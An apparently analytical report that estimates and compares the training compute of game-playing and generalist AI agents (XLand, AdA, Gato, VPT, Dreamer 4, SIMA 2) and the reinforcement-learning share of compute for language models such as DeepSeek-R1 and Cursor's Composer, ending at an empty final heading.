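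The first number is the peak speed Ho used for one TPUv3, and the 0.1 is his assumed utilisation. He gives no reason for that assumption, which is well below the default of 30% to 40% in Epoch AI's guide to such estimates. The 7.3 million seconds, or 85 days, is a compromise between the two training times above. He took the population of 32 from the original paper on population-based training, which used 32 for one task and between 10 and 80 in general. He disregarded the eight agents in the XLand comparison run because that run did not use population-based training.

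Kokotajlo's figure of 30 agents and Ho's of 32 are both guesses, so their similarity is little evidence that either is right. One researcher told Kokotajlo that larger populations bring sharply diminishing returns and doubted that DeepMind had used more than one or two dozen agents.

### What is a TPUv3?

The two estimates also use different amounts of hardware, because "a TPUv3" can mean three things. Google Cloud's *TPU v3*, the technical documentation for customers, describes a chip with two cores and a peak of 123 trillion FLOP/s. Google mounts four of these chips on a board. Chao and Saeta (2019), in *Cloud TPU*, a tutorial by two Google engineers, give the board's peak as 420 trillion FLOP/s. (Four chips at 123 trillion would make 492 trillion, so Google's own figures differ by 17%.)

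Ho's figure of 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is the speed of a four-chip board, so he assumes each agent used eight boards, or 32 chips. The total would be a quarter of his estimate if DeepMind meant eight chips, and an eighth if it meant eight cores, which make up one board.

That last reading is plausible. Google Cloud's code for what it calls "a single v3 TPU" is v3-8, in which the 8 stands for eight cores. Kokotajlo's price also fits. Lennart Heim, who has estimated the cost of several AI training runs, puts the on-demand price of a TPUv3 chip at $2 an hour. At that rate, a four-chip board costs about $5,800 a month, close to the $5,000 Kokotajlo allowed for all eight TPUs.

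At the same rate, the hardware in Ho's estimate would have cost about $4.2 million, eight times Kokotajlo's figure. Both figures use public prices, and Google's own costs were presumably lower.

The best argument for Ho's reading is that DeepMind had already used "TPU" to mean an eight-core board in the AlphaStar paper. But the XLand paper does not describe its machines in enough detail to show that it follows the same convention.

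### How far the estimate can move

The table shows new calculations that vary Ho's assumptions but keep his 85 days. His own estimate is the middle figure in the bottom row. Chip and core speeds are fractions of the 420 trillion FLOP/s he used for a board.

| Meaning of "8 TPUv3s" | 8 agents, 10% utilisation | 32 agents, 10% utilisation | 32 agents, 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cores (one board) | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 9.8 × 10²¹ | 3.9 × 10²² |
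| 8 chips (two boards) | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 2.0 × 10²² | 7.8 × 10²² |
| 8 boards | 2.0 × 10²² | 7.8 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²³ |

A population of eight on single chips gives about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, while raising Ho's utilisation to 40% gives about 3 × 10²³, or 64 times as much. Including the eight-core reading widens the range to a factor of 128. The disagreement over the length of the last generation matters much less.

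A utilisation of 40% would be surprising here. It is typical of large language models, whose layers are thousands of units wide, but the XLand network was tiny. Chao and Saeta explain that a TPU multiplies in a 128 × 128 grid of units. The XLand network's image-processing layers have only 16 or 32 output channels, so in the simplest arrangement they can fill at most an eighth or a quarter of the grid's columns, though software can sometimes pack the work more tightly.

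### Checking the estimate against the network

Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, estimated that the network had 3.5 million parameters. This allows a check on the hardware method. Ho's assumptions imply that each agent used

8 × 4.2 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 6.7 × 10⁹ FLOP per step

while the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter gives

6 × 3.5 × 10⁶ = 2.1 × 10⁷ FLOP per step

The first number is 320 times the second. Population size and number of steps cannot explain this, because both figures are per agent per step. Either the rule undercounts the operations, or Ho overestimated the amount of hardware or its utilisation.

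The rule undercounts because the XLand agents processed images with convolutional layers, which reuse their weights. Stooke and colleagues describe three stages of two residual blocks each, with 16, 32 and 32 channels, and mention max pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. They do not give the filter sizes or how much each pooling step shrinks the image. The new count below assumes the usual layout for such networks, with 3 × 3 filters, one extra convolution at the start of each stage, and pooling that halves the height and width each time.

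| Part of the network | Image size before and after pooling | Multiply-adds per image |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, 16 channels | 72 × 96 → 36 × 48 | 18.9 million |
| Second stage, 32 channels | 36 × 48 → 18 × 24 | 23.9 million |
| Third stage, 32 channels | 18 × 24 → 9 × 12 | 8.0 million |
| Layer that condenses the result to 256 numbers | None | 0.9 million |

The total is about 52 million multiply-adds (1.0 × 10⁸ FLOP) for a forward pass and three times that (3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP) for learning from one step. The rest of the network, mainly a memory and the parts that interpret the goal, adds perhaps a tenth. The convolutional layers contain fewer than 100,000 weights, less than 3% of Hobbhahn's total, but perform about nine-tenths of the operations.

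Weight reuse therefore accounts for a factor of 15 and leaves a factor of 22 unexplained. The agent also needed a forward pass to choose each action, and its opponent or partner usually needed another. Including both raises the count to 5.2 × 10⁸ FLOP per step and narrows the remaining gap to a factor of 13.

Different guesses about the network could narrow the gap further, but probably not close it. Using 5 × 5 filters would multiply the convolutional operations by 2.8. If the image had stayed at full size through every layer, learning from one step would have taken about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP, most of the way to Ho's figure. The mention of max pooling makes this unlikely.

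The rest of the gap is probably on the hardware side. At 5.2 × 10⁸ FLOP per step, utilisation would have been about 0.8% on eight boards, 3% on eight chips and 6% on eight cores. Any of these is possible for such a small network, especially if the TPUs were often idle until the simulation produced new experience.

Stooke and colleagues trained on batches of 64 sequences, each 80 steps long. If that was the total for one agent, eight boards with 64 cores in total would have had one sequence per core. The network's memory has to process a sequence in order, so each core would have done 80 small calculations one after another, which is a very inefficient use of a TPU. Eight cores would have had eight sequences each. The batch size therefore fits the smaller reading better, but does not prove it, since researchers often accept poor efficiency to get results sooner.

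The compute total no longer depends on which reading is right if it comes from the operation count:

5.2 × 10⁸ FLOP × 3.9 × 10¹¹ steps × 8 agents ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

With 32 agents, the estimated training compute is 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and it would be just under 2 × 10²² FLOP if the filters were also 5 × 5.

This count omits some compute. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an explanation of the method for non-specialists, notes that every candidate task took 20 episodes of play without learning. For the 3.4 million tasks in the last generation, this adds less than 10% to that generation's total. Rejected candidates could add much more, but DeepMind does not report how many there were. The count also excludes the regular tests that compared agents and the simulation itself, which runs on Unity, a commercial game engine that cannot run on TPUs.

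The operation count is probably the better estimate of what the agents' networks computed, because it doesn't depend on guesses about utilisation or the meaning of "TPUv3". Its main weakness is the population size, which affects both methods equally. Ho's figure may still be a reasonable measure of the hardware DeepMind reserved, but only if each agent had eight boards.

### Comparisons with brains

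Uncertainty about the agents' operations and parameters also led to differing comparisons with animals. Kokotajlo first estimated about 2 billion operations per step and suggested the agents were about the size of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, or a rat's brain. Someone else argued that a guppy was closer. After Hobbhahn's estimate, it turned out that the agents have fewer parameters than a fruit fly has synapses.

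The first comparison treated operations as if they were parameters, which overstated the network's size by a factor of several hundred. The last comparison understates it, because a brain cannot reuse weights as the network's image-processing layers do and needs a separate synapse for each connection. If each connection is counted separately, those layers alone have about 51 million, 15 times Hobbhahn's parameter count. Neither number is a good measure of what an agent or an animal can do.

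### XLand beside the earlier landmarks

By Ho's estimate, the XLand agents used slightly more compute than OpenAI Five (7.1 × 10²² FLOP), less than half as much as AlphaStar's league (2.0 × 10²³) and a quarter as much as GPT-3 (3.1 × 10²³). The operation count instead gives 1.6–6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than AlphaZero's chess run and about 50 to 200 times less than GPT-3.

The compute estimates for AlphaStar and XLand are not directly comparable, because AlphaStar's assumes 33% utilisation and Ho's estimate for XLand assumes 10%. Comparing hardware time avoids this problem. AlphaStar's league used about 17,000 board-days. The XLand agents used about 22,000 under Ho's assumptions, about 5,400 if there were eight agents instead of 32, and fewer than 700 if each of those eight had a single board. XLand may therefore have used somewhat more hardware time than AlphaStar, or as little as a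 twenty-fifth as much.

In all but the most extreme case in the sensitivity table, the XLand agents needed less compute than AlphaStar's league, although they learned a far wider range of tasks. The comparison shows that an agent could learn to handle unfamiliar tasks within one simulated world without more training compute than the best single-game agents used. It cannot show that learning a wide range of tasks takes little compute in general, because XLand's individual tasks were much simpler than StarCraft II and the agents were not measured against expert human opponents.

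## Did later agents for open-ended worlds use more compute?

Later agents show no clear increase in training compute through 2023. The agents that DeepMind and OpenAI trained for varied simulated worlds in 2022 and 2023 probably took between 2 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10²² FLOP each. That is close to the estimates for the XLand agents and less than a tenth of GPT-3's total. In 2025, DeepMind trained Dreamer 4 from scratch on a larger cluster but did not publish how long the training took. DeepMind's SIMA 2, also from 2025, started from Gemini, Google's family of large language models, whose training probably took far more compute than SIMA 2's predecessors had used.

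### AdA: learning within a few attempts

AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, was DeepMind's successor to the XLand agents. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues trained it in a new version of XLand where each task can have its own rules (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might turn the pair into a purple cube. The agent often cannot see the rules, so it has to experiment, and some combinations destroy objects it needs.

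AdA gets several attempts, called trials, at the same task. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. The network's weights stay fixed during a test, so any improvement comes from what the agent remembers of earlier trials. With more trials, AdA scored higher on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as fast per trial as a pool of 100 human players, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. It failed a few tasks that people could solve, including one that required pushing two objects together with a third.

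### What AdA cost

Bauer and colleagues trained AdA on 64 "TPUv3 devices" for about five weeks. The first week went to a smaller teacher network, which AdA learned partly by imitating for its first 4 billion steps. The hardware method gives

64 devices × 3.02 × 10⁶ s × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

but "device" is as ambiguous as "TPUv3" was for XLand. The table uses the peak speeds that Google gives for a chip and a board.

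| Meaning of "device" | Peak FLOP/s | Total at 10% utilisation | Total at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core | 61.5 trillion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 4.8 × 10²¹ |
| One chip | 123 trillion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 9.5 × 10²¹ |
| Four-chip board | 420 trillion | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 3.3 × 10²² |

An operation count narrows this range, because Bauer and colleagues also published the FLOP per step for each size of network. The single-agent AdA needed 3.2 × 10⁹ for learning and 17.6 × 10⁹ for acting, and trained for 100 billion steps. The teacher needed 4.0 × 10⁹ in all and trained for 25 billion:

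10¹¹ × 20.8 × 10⁹ + 2.5 × 10¹⁰ × 4.0 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

Screening candidate tasks took extra acting steps. In AdA's scaling experiments, there were roughly 10% to 30% as many of these steps as learning steps. Including them would raise the compute estimate to about 2.5 × 10²¹. Utilisation would then have been about 20% if each device was a core, 10% if it was a chip and 3% if it was a board.

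AdA and its teacher both averaged 25 billion steps a week, although AdA needed five times as many operations per step. If both used all 64 devices, something other than arithmetic, perhaps the simulation, limited their training speed.

It is odd that acting cost five times as much as learning, since a forward pass normally costs a third of a full update. Bauer and colleagues suspected poor optimisation. Their figures fit a more specific explanation. AdA's memory stores the inputs to each attention layer for the last 300 steps. To choose a single action, the network has to turn all of those inputs into keys and values, the two sets of numbers that attention works with. For six layers 1,536 wide, this takes

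2 × 2 × 1,536² × 300 × 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

or nearly the whole cost of acting. During learning, the network processes 80 steps at once and shares the work among them. Language models usually avoid the repetition by storing the keys and values themselves. If AdA had done the same, its total might have been around 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so most of its compute may reflect a choice of implementation.

AdA's total training compute falls within the range estimated for the XLand agents by counting operations. But that range covers a whole population of agents, each trained with about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. AdA and its teacher together used more than ten times as much compute as one XLand agent.

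### What AdA gained from scale

Bauer and colleagues compared networks whose Transformers had 6 million to 265 million parameters (41 million to 533 million in the whole network), each trained for 75 billion steps. Larger networks scored higher, especially on the tasks where AdA did worst and when given more trials.

Training every network for the same number of steps gives the larger ones more compute. When Bauer and colleagues instead gave every network 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, performance peaked at about 57 million Transformer parameters. This is weak evidence against larger networks, because the largest one trained for only 5 billion steps at that budget and spent the first 4 billion partly imitating its teacher. It was also at a large disadvantage because of repeated computation in acting. From the smallest network to the largest, the compute used for acting rose 37-fold, while the compute used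 for learning rose only fourfold. When Bauer and colleagues counted only the compute used for learning, larger networks still did better, though by less.

Extending the agent's memory from 600 steps to 4,200 also raised scores, even at equal compute, in a network with 23 million Transformer parameters. Five trials last at most 1,500 steps, yet scores on five trials kept rising as the nominal memory grew beyond 1,800. The nominal figure assumes that information passes from layer to layer, and the network apparently used directly stored steps more easily.

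Increasing the number of tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also raised scores, and the larger of two networks gained more. In another experiment, where every task took place in an empty room, scores fell once networks exceeded 42 million Transformer parameters. With 4,000 different landscapes, scores kept rising up to 75 million parameters, the largest size tested. The two series of networks had different teachers, which may explain some of the difference.

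The teacher made a large difference. After 22 billion steps without a teacher, a network with 265 million Transformer parameters did much worse than one with 23 million, but with a teacher the larger network did better. More compute alone would therefore probably not have produced a much better AdA. The experiments cover only a 44-fold range of Transformer sizes, mostly with one run per setting, so they provide little basis for extrapolation.

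### Gato and VPT: learning from recordings

AdA learned by practising. Two agents from 2022 learned mainly by imitation, the way a language model learns to continue text.

Gato, from DeepMind, is a single Transformer that can play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, converted all of these tasks into sequences of tokens and trained the network to predict the text and actions in them. They published enough to apply both methods of estimation. Gato has 1.2 billion parameters and trained for a million updates, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens:

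6 × 1.2 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ × 512 × 1,024 ≈ 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

Training took about four days on a 16 × 16 slice of TPU v3s. If the slice had 256 chips, utilisation was 35%, which is normal for a large Transformer.

This total excludes the compute used to train the agents that Gato imitated. About 85% of Gato's training data came from control tasks, and for the simulated ones DeepMind recorded specialist agents that had learned by RL, usually one for each environment. Gato reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of 604 tasks, but the specialists still beat it on Atari. The specialists' training compute needs to be added only for someone starting without the recordings.

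A later open project in the style of Gato used much less compute. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024) reports training for about nine days on eight V100 GPUs. At 30% utilisation, that is 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a sixteenth of Gato's total.

OpenAI's agent VPT plays only Minecraft, but that game has no fixed goal and generates a new world each time. Players gather materials and craft them into better tools. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, wanted to train the agent on online videos of people playing, but these videos do not show which keys the players pressed. They paid contractors to play while software recorded their actions, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer actions from video. That network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online footage for the main network to imitate.

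The main network has half a billion parameters and trained for about nine days on 720 V100s. That implies 7 × 10²¹ FLOP at 10% utilisation and 2.8 × 10²² at 40%. Counting six FLOP per parameter per frame, over 30 passes through about 5 billion frames, gives only 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but that is a lower bound for a network that processes images.

VPT learned to make a crafting table from imitation alone, but it made 0.19 per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After further training with RL, it could craft diamond tools, which take a skilled player more than 20 minutes. The hardware figures above exclude the RL stage. A later DeepMind paper on Dreamer 4 gives the length of that stage as 194,000 hours of play, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ steps. If VPT learned from each step once, RL added about 12% to the operations used in pretraining.

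### Dreamer 4: practising in a learned world

The Dreamer agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and then practise inside it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer 3 found diamonds in Minecraft within 100 million environment steps, without human data. That is less than a hundredth of VPT's RL experience, although Dreamer 3 had simpler crafting controls.

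In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 without any practice in the real game. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of the recordings made by OpenAI's contractors. It obtained a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long games and an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29%. Hafner and colleagues say that it used 100 times less data than VPT, but they count all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI found. The ratio is about 28 if only the 70,000 hours left after filtering are counted.

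Dreamer 4 has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 256 to 1,024 TPU v5p chips, but Hafner and colleagues do not say how long the main run lasted. A v5p peaks at 459 trillion FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation each day of training would have used between 4 × 10²¹ and 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. One day would have matched or exceeded the compute of Gato's entire run. Matching GPT-3 would have taken 19 days on 1,024 chips or 77 days on 256.

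XLand and Minecraft run on ordinary software, but Dreamer 4's agent practices in a world simulated by a neural network. The network needs four forward passes to produce each frame, so the agent's training compute includes the compute used for simulation.

Hafner and colleagues also tested whether inherited pretraining was a good substitute for training on the game itself. They trained several agents to imitate the same recordings and measured how often each made an iron pickaxe. An agent trained from scratch succeeded 0.6% of the time, and one built on Gemma 3, Google's openly available model for text and images, succeeded 11% of the time. An agent built on Dreamer 4's world model succeeded 17% of the time before any practice. That world model was trained on the game, with substantially less compute than Gemma 3's pretraining used.

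### SIMA and SIMA 2: starting from a pretrained model

DeepMind's SIMA, from 2024, followed short instructions such as "Go to the campfire" in several commercial video games. Like a human player, it took the screen image as input and acted through a keyboard and mouse. Its image-processing parts were pretrained, but it learned language from scratch, and its vocabulary was limited to the words in its gameplay data.

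*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini. The team trained it on recorded gameplay mixed with Gemini's ordinary pretraining data, then with RL on tasks whose success software could check. SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA's success rate in the games both agents had trained on. On a Minecraft benchmark that neither had trained on, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories and SIMA in two.

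The paper does not give SIMA 2's parameter count, amount of training data, number of chips or length of training, so neither of the standard methods for estimating training compute can be used. It also gives no compute figure for SIMA or Gemini Flash-Lite.

There are good arguments both for and against counting Gemini's pretraining as part of SIMA 2's compute. SIMA 2 can follow instructions in French or in emoji, although its gameplay data was in English, so some of its abilities clearly come from Gemini. But without the extra training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. Google would also have trained Gemini even if it had never built SIMA 2. The most useful account would give both the total compute, for comparing SIMA 2 with agents trained from scratch, and the added compute, for estimating how much another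 such agent would need.

Even the added compute would be hard to define. In one experiment, the SIMA Team let SIMA 2 teach itself ASKA, a game it had not trained on. One Gemini model proposed tasks, and another watched videos of the attempts and scored them. SIMA 2 went from passing fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks to passing all of them, as scored by Gemini. In a further experiment, the environment also came from a neural network, Genie 3, which generates interactive worlds. Only SIMA 2 was learning, but running the other networks to train it also took compute.

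### Did the line grow, or did it join the language models?

| System | Compute for its own training (FLOP) | What that figure leaves out | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand agents, 2021 | 1.6–6.5 × 10²¹ by operations; 7.8 × 10²² by Ho's hardware estimate | Simulation, rejected tasks | Weak: population size and utilisation unknown |
| Gato, 2022 | 3.8 × 10²¹ | The specialist agents it imitated | Good: two methods agree |
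| VPT, 2022 | 0.7–2.8 × 10²² | RL stage, labelling network | Fair: chips and days published |
| AdA, 2023 | About 2.5 × 10²¹, including its teacher | Simulation | Good: developers' own FLOP per step |
| Dreamer 4, 2025 | 0.4–1.6 × 10²² per day | Nothing large | Weak: length of run missing |
| SIMA 2, 2025 | Unknown | Gemini's pretraining, and the models that set and scored tasks | None |

The totals show no upward trend from 2021 to 2023. AdA, the latest of the four agents, used less compute than VPT and probably less than Gato. If Ho's figure for XLand is right, compute even fell over the period. But the agents had different aims, and four systems from two companies are too few to establish a trend.

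Dreamer 4 may be an exception to this pattern, even though it didn't use a language model. At peak speed, its largest cluster was at least 17 times as fast as AdA's, but only about five times as fast as the one OpenAI used for VPT three years earlier. Its smallest cluster was barely faster than VPT's. It is impossible to tell whether total compute grew in proportion without knowing how long the run lasted.

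SIMA 2 is built on a pretrained language model, Gemini Flash-Lite. The SIMA Team cites other 2025 game agents built on pretrained models, such as ByteDance's Lumine. The size of the increase in compute is unknown because Flash-Lite's pretraining compute is undisclosed. The European Commission's example of a language model with only 3.8 billion parameters took about 30 times as much compute as AdA. If Flash-Lite took at least that much, SIMA 2's total compute, including pretraining, is well above that of Gato, VPT and AdA, even if DeepMind used very little compute for the gameplay training.

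## How much compute goes into language-model agents, and how much of it is reinforcement learning?

DeepSeek-V3, an openly published language model from December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, ten times as much as GPT-3. Outside estimates for leading commercial models of 2025 and 2026 range from 5 × 10²⁵ to about 10²⁷ FLOP. Reinforcement learning (RL) was a small part of the total until recently. RL for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. xAI reported that RL for Grok 4, released six months later, took about as much compute as pretraining. Composer 1.5, a 2026 coding agent from the software company Cursor, is the clearest case of a model whose later training used more compute than its pretraining.

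### The two-stage account

Everything that follows a language model's pretraining is called post-training. It usually includes RL and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. If the fine-tuning is small enough to ignore, the total is roughly

C ≈ 6N × D + 10N × T

where N is the number of active parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens and T the number of tokens the model writes during RL. The 10 is the per-token count for RL with a reference model.

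By this formula, RL uses as many operations as pretraining when T reaches 0.6 × D. DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so for RL to match pretraining compute, it would have to generate nearly 9 trillion tokens, or about 89 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each.

Continued pretraining makes it harder to separate RL compute from the rest. In this stage, a company trains a finished model on more text, often computer code, before starting RL. Some developers' figures combine this stage with RL, and others combine RL with fine-tuning, so a large figure for "post-training" or "our training" may include little RL.

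RL can be a small share of training compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 GPU-hours for a model whose training began with continued pretraining. Fine-tuning took about 17,200 of those hours and RL took 763. Post-training made up 34% of the recorded time, but RL alone made up only 1.4%.

### Why RL needs so many GPU-hours

RL takes a larger share of GPU-hours than of operations, because generating text leaves much of a GPU's computing capacity idle. In pretraining, the text already exists, so the GPU can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the model's active weights from memory. During RL, the model generates text one token at a time, so each read produces only one new token for each attempt in progress. Running more attempts in parallel helps, but each one takes up memory with stored results from its earlier tokens, so fewer attempts fit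 on a chip as they get longer.

Agents' tasks make this worse. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions attempts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. A model that writes 80 tokens a second needs about 42 minutes to write 200,000 tokens in one attempt. Running software tests and other tools takes more time, during which the GPU may be idle.

Cursor reduces waiting by generating attempts and updating the model on separate groups of machines, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). An attempt may then come from an outdated version of the model, which can make training unstable, so Cursor sends new weights to the generating machines even in the middle of an attempt.

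In M1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, seven of every eight layers use a form of attention that takes less compute. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) estimates that M1 needs about a quarter as many FLOP as DeepSeek-R1 to generate 100,000 tokens. A model with such a design can get the same amount of RL practice with fewer operations, so lower RL compute does not always mean less practice.

### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3

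The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about V3 to apply both standard methods. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. With the token count from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024),

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give a figure 18 times too high. The formula leaves out attention and some extra layers that predict more than one token ahead, so the true figure is somewhat higher than it gives.

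DeepSeek also reports 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining. It used the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. Dividing the operations by the time gives the speed each chip achieved:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 s) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

That is 35% of the H800's peak for 16-bit arithmetic, well within the normal range. But DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the peak is twice as high, and utilisation was only 17% of that peak. Someone estimating the total from the GPU-hours and an assumed 40% utilisation would have overestimated it by 15% using the 16-bit peak, or by a factor of 2.3 using the 8-bit peak.

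DeepSeek may have estimated the 2.664 million GPU-hours from the cluster's measured speed instead of logging the whole run. The total is exactly its reported rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens. The two methods would give similar totals if training ran as smoothly as DeepSeek reports, with no need to go back to an earlier version of the model.

Extending V3's context to 128,000 tokens took another 119,000 GPU-hours. All of V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of the pretraining time. That figure excludes the training of an early R1 model that generated some of the post-training data.

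### What RL added for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek made two reasoning models from V3's pretrained base. It trained R1-Zero with RL alone, mostly on mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers software could check. R1 also learned from examples and from rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the cost of each part of the training.

| Part | H800 GPU-hours | Share of V3's pretraining hours |
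|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 147,000 | 5.5% |

At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $294,000, compared with $5.3 million for V3's pretraining. The $294,000 excludes preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips.

The share in FLOP was probably much smaller. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 responses each, or 5.3 million responses in all. DeepSeek shows their average length only on a chart, as a curve that rises during training. Suppose the average over the whole run was 8,000 tokens. Then

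5.3 × 10⁶ × 8,000 × 10 × 37 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.6 × 10²² FLOP

or about 0.5% of V3's pretraining, although R1-Zero used 3.8% as many GPU-hours. Each chip would have averaged 4.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, an eighth of its speed in pretraining. With an average of 16,000 tokens, the RL share would be 1% and the speed a quarter. Attention would raise all of these RL figures, especially for the longest responses.

The choice of unit can therefore change the ratio of RL to pretraining by a factor of four to eight, even for one run on one type of chip. GPU-hours are a better measure of what RL cost DeepSeek, while FLOP is a better measure of how much computation it involved.

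### Later open models

MiniMax trained M1 with RL on mathematics, logic, programming contests and software repairs, among other tasks. *MiniMax-M1* reports that the full run took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs and cost $534,700 in rental. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours, 75% more than DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and R1 together.

Before the RL, MiniMax continued pretraining its earlier model, which has 45.9 billion active parameters, on another 7.5 trillion tokens:

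6 × 45.9 × 10⁹ × 7.5 × 10¹² ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This would have taken 1.7 million GPU-hours at the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3. RL therefore used perhaps 15% as many GPU-hours as the continued pretraining, and a smaller share if we include the earlier model's original pretraining.

DeepSeek raised its post-training budget during 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) argues that open models had lagged on hard tasks partly because their developers used too little compute for post-training, and puts V3.2's post-training budget at more than 10% of its pretraining compute. If "pretraining" means V3's original 2.664 million GPU-hours, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than MiniMax's. DeepSeek also continued pretraining V3.2 on 946 billion tokens to adapt it to a kind of attention that needs less compute. This added about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6% of the original pretraining compute.

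The 10% covers all post-training. DeepSeek first used RL to train specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, agentic coding and web search. These specialists generated training data for the final model, which then went through thousands of further RL steps. If the budget includes all the specialists, the final model's own RL may be well below 10%. If it does not, the budget understates the total compute used for V3.2.

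DeepSeek's next model depends even more on specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training an expert for each area with fine-tuning and RL, then teaching a single model to imitate them all. In this last step, the final model writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each token toward the experts'. Most of the RL therefore goes into the experts rather than the final model. The European Commission's guidelines let developers leave out the training of teacher models, so much of this RL might not count toward the model's total compute.

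### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent called Composer. It trains the agent in copies of the environment its customers use, where the agent can read and edit files, run commands and search the web.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) makes the strongest claim by any developer about the balance of compute between pretraining and post-training. Cursor scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1, and says that post-training consequently used more compute than pretraining the base model had. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL had already used more than 5% as much compute as pretraining, which is similar to R1's share in GPU-hours. Cursor does not name the base model or give a total in FLOP, and post-training would exceed pretraining much more easily if the base model were small.

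Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor did not mention the base model at first. After some users complained, Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute for the final model came from the base (The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026). For Composer 2.5, built on the same base two months later, Cursor put its own share of the compute at 85% (The Decoder, *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*).

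These shares mean that Cursor added three times the base model's compute for Composer 2 and 5.7 times for Composer 2.5. But both figures combine RL with continued pretraining, which also used a lot of compute. RL alone used more compute than the base model's pretraining only if it made up more than a third of the added compute for Composer 2, or more than 18% for Composer 2.5. Both seem likely because Cursor had already scaled up RL so much for Composer 1.5, but the published shares do not prove either.

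A rough total in FLOP depends on how much text Kimi K2.5 learned from. With 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek-V3, the base would have taken 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and with 30 trillion 5.8 × 10²⁴. Dividing by the base's share gives

- 1.2–2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Composer 2
- 1.9–3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Composer 2.5

These totals also assume that Cursor compared FLOP. If it compared GPU-hours or dollars, the totals are probably too high, because RL performs fewer operations per GPU-hour.

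In May 2026, Cursor was training its next, larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, instead of building on another developer's base model. It was using ten times as much total compute as Composer 2.5, which would be 1.9–3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP based on the estimate for Composer 2.5. *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026), a Chinese news report by 智东西, reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the model has 1.5 trillion parameters and had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. That much compute would take four to eight weeks on 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's B300 at 35% utilisation, so the claims are at least consistent with one another.

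### OpenAI's and xAI's charts

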